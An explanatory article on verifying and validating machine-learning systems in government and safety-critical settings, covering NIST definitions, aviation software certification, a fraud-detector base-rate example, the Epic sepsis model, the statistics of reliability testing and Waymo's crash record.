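# Verification and Validation of AI Systems in Government and Critical Applications

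## What do verification and validation mean for an AI system?

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verifying a system means checking that it meets the requirements its builders worked to. Validating it means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use, in the setting where people will use it. A hospital alarm that sounds at the volume in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if staff can't hear it on a noisy ward.

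Engineers have long verified and validated aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Both tasks get harder when part of the system learned its behaviour from data. US government agencies group the work under the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

Verification and validation matter most for two groups of systems. The first is AI that public bodies use in decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or whose claim gets investigated. US federal policy classes much of this as "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The second is systems whose failure can injure people or cut off an essential service. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, gives examples including flight controls, train brakes, ventilators, power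 grids, water treatment and emergency call systems.

### The terms

A requirement is a single condition that a system has to meet, such as the brakes engaging within a tenth of a second of the signal. A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do, and in practice it gathers the requirements in one place. The most useful source for the other terms is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV for AI, defines them roughly as follows.

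| Term | Meaning | Example from NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finding out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, by a defined and documented method | An organisation compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs |
| Verification | An evaluation whose goal is to ensure that what the developers produced meets the requirements they started from | A software provider wants to know that its AI system meets the client's specifications |
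| Validation | An evaluation whose goal is to ensure that the product meets the requirements of its intended use | An organisation buying an AI system checks that it meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring stated characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure | An evaluator counts how many inputs from a fixed dataset get the expected response |

Evaluation is the broad concept. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one method that can serve either goal. Some evaluations involve no testing, such as a mathematical proof about a program or interviews with the staff who will use it.

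Verification and validation also require different knowledge. Someone who has the system and its specification can verify it. Validation, according to NIST, requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's particular needs. For AI, different people tend to have this knowledge. The developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. A developer working alone therefore can't really validate a product, even if they can verify it.

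None of these terms is specific to AI. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, Laura Pullum writes that the high-level definitions stay the same when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the AI part as a subsystem, and check it and its connections to the rest of the system as they would for any other subsystem. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, so those two are probably the most stable of the four.

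The rest is less settled. On 30 July 2026, NIST still had only the outline of its TEVV standard. A week later, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments, invited comments on the definitions. Readers of newer US documents will also see "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to make that change in official communications and non-statutory documents.

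AI companies often use "evaluation" more narrowly than NIST does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the typical evaluation as giving a system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, though some evaluations look at a company's safety procedures instead. In NIST's terms, the typical case is mostly testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure such results mean much outside the settings tested. This is a complaint about missing validation, although he did not put it that way.

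### Learned components and their data

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, to build a program that looks for fraud in benefit claims, developers collect past claims labelled "fraud" or "honest". A training algorithm runs the claims through a mathematical model, measures the errors with a formula called a loss function, and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce those errors. A large model has millions or billions of parameters. The National Academies note that the errors rarely reach zero, and even zero errors on the training data would not guarantee correct results on new cases.

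The finished model turns a claim into a score. Ordinary code around it fetches the claim, compares the score with a threshold and puts a flag on a caseworker's screen. The model is one component of the system, so checks on the model alone can miss many problems. NIST gives the example of an organisation that tests the security of its model and believes it has tested the whole system, when it never looked at the infrastructure.

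Developers usually split their data into three parts:

- Training data, from which the algorithm sets the parameters.
- A validation set, on which the developers compare different versions of the model and choose settings.
- Test data, which they hold back until the end to estimate how well the chosen version will do on cases it has not seen.

The third part is needed because choosing between versions of a model is also a way of fitting it to the data. If a team compares a hundred versions on one validation set, the best score will be partly due to luck on that set and will overstate how well the chosen version performs.

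**A high score on a "validation set" does not validate a system in the engineering sense.** The training, validation and test sets commonly come from one collection of data, so the score shows only that the model performs well on cases like those it was trained on. It does not show whether this year's claimants resemble the people in that collection, or whether caseworkers can act sensibly on the flag. NIST gives a similar caution about "test data", which in machine learning often means any input from outside the training set, whether or not anyone is running a formal test. When a vendor calls a model "validated", the buyer should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

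### How a conventional critical system wins approval

The National Academies define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society will tolerate. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service. The job of safety engineers is to find every way the system could do harm, estimate the severity and probability of each, and change the design until the risk is tolerable.

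Commercial aviation shows how safe a critical technology can be. In 2022, the fatality risk on jet aircraft was 0.11 per million flights. According to the National Academies, a person flying every day at that level of risk would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft can fail and grade each failure by its consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stated the governing principle in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which says that catastrophic failure conditions must be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. The current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a method for calculating the average probability of a failure per flight hour.

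The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit assumes an aircraft's systems may together cause at most one accident in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally gives each condition a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the limit is more a convention than a measurement.

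A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by flying one aircraft. For hardware, engineers calculate it instead. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. This calculation does not work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistake and will fail together.

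The aviation standard for software is DO-178C. RTCA, the US body that publishes it, issued the first version in 1981 and the current one in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Under DO-178C, developers must provide evidence of how they specified, wrote and checked a program, and the requirements are stricter when a failure could do more harm. The standard does not assign the program a failure rate.

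The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes how this works in an application for approval. An aircraft-wide safety analysis assigns each piece of software a level according to the severity of the failures it could contribute to. Level A is the most demanding. DO-178C lists the objectives for each level, activities that would meet them, and the evidence that would show they have been met. The developer should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, send certain documents to the FAA, and provide any others on request.

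Traceability links each hazard to the requirements, code and tests that address it. Suppose the hazard analysis finds that a sudden nose-down command near the ground would be catastrophic. A system requirement then limits how fast the software may move the control surface. A more detailed software requirement implements that limit, specific lines of code carry it out, and specific tests exercise those lines. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction and spot code that no requirement calls for or a requirement that no test covers. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from a software vendor, calls traceability the "backbone" that auditors expect.

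For more critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to check certain items, though that person can work for the same company. The FAA provides a further independent review from outside the company. If the developer later changes approved software, it must analyse the effect of the change and repeat whatever verification the analysis shows is necessary. In many industries, the developer also compiles its evidence into a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

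DO-178C is voluntary in a limited sense. The FAA calls it an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". EASA, the European regulator, also allows alternatives in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but only if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

DO-178C is rigorous but mostly concerns verification. It gives good reason to believe that the code meets its requirements, although flawless code can still implement a bad requirement. Before the software team begins, the engineers of the whole aircraft decide whether the requirements are the right ones.

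### A fraud detector that passes verification and fails validation

An invented example shows the same gap in a public agency. The agency orders a program to detect benefits fraud. The specification requires the program to catch 95% of fraudulent claims and clear 95% of honest ones. An independent laboratory confirms that the supplier's program achieves exactly these rates, so verification succeeds.

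The agency then runs the program on 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,900 people flagged, 4,950 (84%) are innocent. If the agency stops payment whenever the program raises a flag, it cuts off about five honest claimants for every fraudster, so the program is unfit for this use even though it meets its specification.

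The cause is the rarity of fraud. Among flagged claims the innocent share is

(0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0495 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.84.

The specification gives the program's two rates, both 95%, but not the rate of fraud among the agency's claimants, which is 1%. Suppose a laboratory tested the program on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, as testers commonly do when one kind is rare. It would find that only 5% of the people flagged were innocent. That figure would be correct for the test data, but it would not predict the share of innocent people among those flagged at the agency.

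Validation also depends on what the agency does with a flag, so the same program with the same error rates can pass for one use and fail for another. If a flag only sends the file to a caseworker and payment continues in the meantime, 5,900 reviews turn up 950 frauds (16%), where the same number of random reviews would find about 59 (1%). The agency might reasonably call that a success, provided it has enough staff for the reviews and they don't treat a flag as proof.

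Measured risk can also change when people start to use a system. In a pilot, NIST (2025) scored three applications for risk on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It examined each through model testing, red teaming (people try to provoke bad behaviour) and field testing with users. An application meant to discuss television shows without spoilers scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in the field. A meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 2.80. Part of the change comes from the method, because only the field scores include users' opinions. But when only annotators' labels are counted, the television application's score still rose, to 3.58, and the meal planner's still fell, to 3.56. Three applications in a pilot are limited evidence, but they show that model testing can underestimate or overestimate the risk found in the field.

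The fraud detector's failure was a failure of specification. If the agency had required that at most half of the people flagged be innocent, verification would have caught the problem. A good validation exercise often leads to a better specification. With fraud at 1%, the new requirement would force the program to clear about 99% of honest claims instead of 95%. The agency would still have to decide that half is tolerable and measure the rate of fraud among its own claimants, because no supplier can determine that rate from the program. Validation results can also become outdated. If fraud fell to 0.5% and the original program didn't change, the innocent share of those flagged would rise from 84% to 91%.

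## Why do the methods used for ordinary software not carry over to machine learning?

Approval of conventional software depends on tracing hazards through requirements and code to tests. A learned component breaks this chain in several places because it has no written rule for turning inputs into correct outputs, nobody chose the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a test on one input gives only weak evidence about similar inputs.

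The National Academies conclude that learned components don't yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in all conditions. They also blame a divide between professions, in which machine learning researchers mostly study components in isolation and seldom write formal specifications, while safety standards require components that engineers can interpret and trace. The committee used information available through the end of 2024 and considered only systems that can cause physical harm, though most of its reasoning applies equally to a fraud detector.

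### Training examples in place of a specification

According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is its training examples. Developers of a road-sign detector collect photographs instead of writing down what a stop sign looks like. People draw a box around each sign and label it, and the training algorithm fits the model to these labeled boxes.

Any flaw in the examples, such as a missing box or a wrong label, therefore becomes a flaw in the specification. The benefits agency from the previous section would face a subtler flaw, because its past claims labelled "honest" include frauds that no investigator caught. A model could match the labels perfectly and still clear every kind of fraud that the agency has always missed.

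The training examples are also inevitably incomplete, because nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from a laser distance sensor. Engineers therefore have to assume that an input between two training examples will get a response between their labels. The National Academies say that safety depends on this assumption and that some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying it.

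A better specification would help, but nobody knows how to write one for images. A program can check whether a control surface moves faster than a numerical limit, but there is no similar check for "there is a car in this image". A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and cars seen from different angles in different light share no simple pattern in them. This also makes it hard to say whether a dataset covers the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies point out that every image is quite far from every other when measured pixel by pixel. The difficulty is smaller when the inputs are a few measured quantities, such as height and speed.

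Developers can specify in writing the accuracy they need in each scenario, how much data to collect, and which variations in weather or traffic the data must include. But they can't specify the rule that connects an image to the right answer, so a reviewer can't compare the code with that rule, as they normally would.

### Shortcut learning

A training algorithm keeps any pattern that reduces errors on the training examples, even one unrelated to the task. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Test photographs from the same collection would probably show the same link between bears and snow, so such a system could score well and still mistake a dog in a snowy garden for a bear.

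Developers who suspect a shortcut can swap the backgrounds and see whether the answers change, or use tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. They can also add photographs of bears on grass and retrain. These methods work best for correlations that somebody has thought of. The National Academies describe these explanation tools as labour-intensive and list practical ways of preventing or even detecting shortcuts as an open research problem. Ordinary programs can also contain absurd rules, but a reviewer can read them in the code.

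### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. The National Academies give three causes:

- The training data leaves out part of the operational domain. A detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs will struggle with signs in harsh conditions.
- The developers trained the model on simulations, often because real examples of dangerous events are scarce, and the simulations differ from reality.
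- The mix of cases changes, so that cases which were rare in training become common.

The last cause is easy to overlook because the model can perform as well as before on each type of case. Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 1% of common cases and 20% of unusual ones. Its overall error rate is about 2% in a university hospital where 5% of cases are unusual, but 8.6% in a rural hospital where 40% are. Training tends to produce models like this because errors on rare cases add little to the average error.

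Machine learning models can perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. The National Academies cite studies in which models trained on particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on other machines, and they report that systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal disease do poorly on data from different hospitals or devices. They also describe a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second, but lost easily to the human champions after the track changed slightly.

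Ideally, a system would recognise when it has left its operational domain and stop. But the detector for this is often a learned component that makes its own errors. Neural networks also learn only the features that their training task requires, so an object that is unfamiliar in some other respect may go undetected. Developers can test a detector on kinds of novelty they already know about, but the National Academies note that developers can't check before deployment whether these resemble what the system will encounter. For large language models, the domain is also hard to define.

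### No parts to check separately

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained model which has stopped learning is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The problems that people sometimes attribute to randomness arise because engineers can't break the model's behaviour down into pieces. A conventional program consists of functions that a reviewer can read and test one at a time. The largest image classifier that Tan and Le (2019) introduced in *EfficientNet* has 66 million parameters, and no reviewer could pick out the ones that recognise school buses. The National Academies consider it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting the inside of a large network, although researchers are working on ways to explain what networks do.

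Ordinary software usually has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers group inputs that the code handles in the same way and test a few from each group. This method is less reliable for image networks, because a network can classify two images differently even when they look identical to a person. In one demonstration, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a school bus caused AlexNet, a network from 2012, to classify it as an ostrich. In 2018, researchers put stickers on stop signs, and a model classified them as speed limit signs.

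These attacks work because an image contains so many numbers. A simplified model might multiply each of the 150,528 numbers by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "school bus". An attacker can nudge every number slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. Each nudge is invisible, but their combined effect on the score can be large enough to change the answer. According to the National Academies, researchers had not got accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks. Accidental changes, such as noise in an ultrasound scan by an inexperienced operator, can matter too.

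### Retraining makes earlier evidence stale

A self-driving car will eventually encounter things on public roads that were not in its training data. If a new type of vehicle appears, developers need to collect examples of it, retrain the perception model and perhaps change how the car plans its path. The National Academies treat this cycle of data collection and retraining as a requirement for any system that operates in such an environment.

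Developers who change conventional software need to repeat only the verification that the change affects. Retraining can alter any parameter in a model, so developers may not be able to treat any part of it as unaffected. Suppose the old version of a car's vision model misreads 500 of 10,000 test images and the new version misreads 400. The new version is better on average, but 150 of its 400 errors could be on images that the old version read correctly, and some of those could be stop signs. Road trials of the old version are therefore poor evidence about the new one. Developers have to choose between keeping a model that slowly goes out of date and using an updated model supported by much less evidence.

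### 97% against one in a billion

The National Academies say that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone can't meet that baseline. The conclusion is sound, but the comparison is a poor argument for it.

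The 97.0% comes from Tan and Le and is a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The same model's single best guess was correct 84.3% of the time, so it was wrong about five times as often as the 97.0% suggests. The figure is also too old to represent the best algorithm of 2025. Even in 2019, Tan and Le left some competitors out of their comparison, including models trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

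The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹ figure. In aviation, the limit is per flight hour and applies to catastrophic failure of the aircraft, whereas ImageNet errors are per image. A camera taking 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean about 1,080 wrong answers every hour. That would be intolerable if each one caused an accident, but a system that combines many images can still work despite individual errors.

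Pai shows how to convert between the two. His example is a system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about no-entry signs. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector processes 12 images of the sign, and the software confirms it if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is

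Σ (k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images are misses. This is about 1 in 20,000, well inside the limit of 1 in 5,000. So 90% accuracy per image is enough here, partly because the limit is a lenient one. The pilots are still looking for the signs themselves, and the safety analysis rates the failure as minor.

However, successive video images are not independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the detector either succeeds on all 12 images or fails on all 12, the system misses one sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges this dependence, so he uses the calculation only to set the requirement. Engineers would still have to verify the detector on realistic sequences.

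Persistent errors can be fatal. According to the National Academies, an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

The core of the National Academies' argument is sound even without the two numbers. Learned perception makes errors often enough to show up in ordinary tests. Designers can't make these errors extremely rare just by running the same model again, because its errors tend to occur together, so other parts of the system have to catch them. It is also impractical to demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ by testing alone.

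### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software to alert hospital staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Many hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much evidence about its accuracy.

Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model independently of Epic in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with what then happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

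Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Michigan study found 0.63. If a score of 6 or more triggers an alert, the study's results work out as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
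| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. This was a failure of validation, because even if the software calculated every score exactly as Epic intended, the scores were not much use for finding sepsis in these patients. The study covered one hospital system and could not separate the possible causes, which include differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's training data.

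Those results describe the model as it was in 2018 and 2019. Epic has since released a second version, which Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint covering 31,951 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they used the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The same change in method lowered the share of correct alerts from 14.5% to 4%.

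The 0.86 is the fairer figure to compare with Michigan's 0.63, so the new version may well be better, although the patients differed. But staff see predictions one at a time as they arrive, and measured that way, most alerts are still false.

### Are people and older software any better?

A sceptic can fairly ask why machine learning should meet a standard that nothing else meets. Human drivers have no written specification for recognising a pedestrian, and a driving test samples very few of the conditions they will face. Older software has a similar weakness, since DO-178C relies on a rigorous development process and sets no failure rate, an omission that Pai describes as intentional. Requiring a learned component to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore hold it to a standard that conventional flight software never had to meet.

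This is a good argument against the number but a weaker one against the underlying worry. The rigorous process consists largely of tracing requirements to code and reviewing the code, and engineers can do little of either for a learned component. Without the process or the number, a regulator has little evidence for judging the component.

The comparison with people is more persuasive, at least where a model does the same job as a person. The National Academies accept that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, and an agency would be foolish to reject a model for errors that its own staff make more often. But that comparison requires measuring both the model and the staff on the agency's own cases. In Michigan, the sepsis model identified only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, so it added little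 to what the staff were already doing. A model's systematic errors can also affect more people than a caseworker's, because they occur in every office that uses the model rather than in a single caseload.

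## How much can testing alone show?

Engineers can do little tracing or code review for a learned component, so most of the evidence about it has to come from tests. A small amount of testing can support a modest claim about reliability, but the amount required grows in proportion to the claim and becomes impractical for the most critical systems.

### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is 5% or less, a system this bad would rarely get through the whole test. Testers who see a perfect run can then say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

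n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

For a failure probability of one in a thousand, n is 2,995. A benefits agency could run that many old claims through a program in an afternoon, but someone would have to know the right answer to each. For one failure in a billion hours, n is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. A single failure during testing would raise the required total from 3 ÷ p to about 4.7 ÷ p.

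The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the system's failure rate is below p. The trials also have to be independent. Successive video images are not, so three thousand images from one drive may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't establish very high reliability. They concern ordinary software, but their reasoning treats the program as a black box, so it applies equally to learned components.

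*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, starts from a requirement of at most one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. The paper then shows that the obvious shortcuts don't work.

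One shortcut for estimating reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the pace of improvement. In one cited experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

One way to make a program more reliable is to have three teams write it separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

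Testers also cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

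Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement takes only 1.3 years to test. Flight controls receive 10 or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. A program that scores benefit claims is much closer to the slow case, but the bottleneck in testing it is usually finding out which answers were right.

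Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior belief about a program, after t₀ hours without failure,

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for a thousand hours without failure, an observer can give it even odds of running for another thousand, so establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require observing the system for a billion hours without failure.

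Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In the tests of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. A development method's track record also gives limited assurance. If the method has succeeded on all n past projects, they put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 92% after 10 projects.

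Littlewood and Strigini defend the one-in-a-billion requirement because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They also accept that many useful systems need much less reliability. A moderately reliable surgical robot, for example, could reduce risk because human surgeons fail quite often.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's most demanding level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

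These limits on testing don't rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of US telephone switches, which met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The evidence for their reliability came from operating very many of them, so it was available only after people had decided to rely on them.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

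The number is much larger if some failures occur, and much smaller for less serious outcomes.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
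| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When RAND published these figures, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

The last row depends heavily on the assumed improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of testing to show a lower death rate. A very large improvement can be detected in far fewer miles, which is roughly what has happened with injuries.

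### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The main peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. It divides crashes into 11 types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Overall, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

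Waymo's page applies the same methods to the larger mileage. It compares the crashes Waymo must report to the federal road safety regulator with police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are inferred from Waymo's percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

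| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) |

A biased benchmark is a more serious worry than chance, which can't explain gaps this wide. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%.

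Another criticism, relayed in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that comparing new, sensor-equipped vehicles with an average fleet that includes old cars mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance.

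The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those in state police databases. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22% of 736 crashes across all companies met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

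The 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance variation in the number of crashes, the interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The judgement about which crashes to count adds uncertainty, but the researchers would have had to count about 200 for the gap to disappear.

The result varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer "on a limited scale."

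Deaths can't yet be compared with any confidence. Waymo's page reports only a combined rate for deaths and serious injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have only three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a record of no deaths would barely support a claim that Waymo's rate is lower, and one death would leave the claim unproven. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely if the two fall together.

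Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. This is consistent with RAND's argument, which was about proof before release. Waymo's cars drove these miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so other road users bore the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Developers can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release, so they look for tests that let them learn more from each mile. Each method relies on an assumption to reduce the amount of driving needed.

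Results from simulation carry over to the real world only if the simulated world causes the same failures about as often. *TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to test the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 episodes gave an estimate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The planner could be poor or the simulated traffic unrealistically harsh, and the simulation alone can't show which. The planner also received the true positions of the surrounding objects, so the result excludes any mistakes a learned vision system might make.

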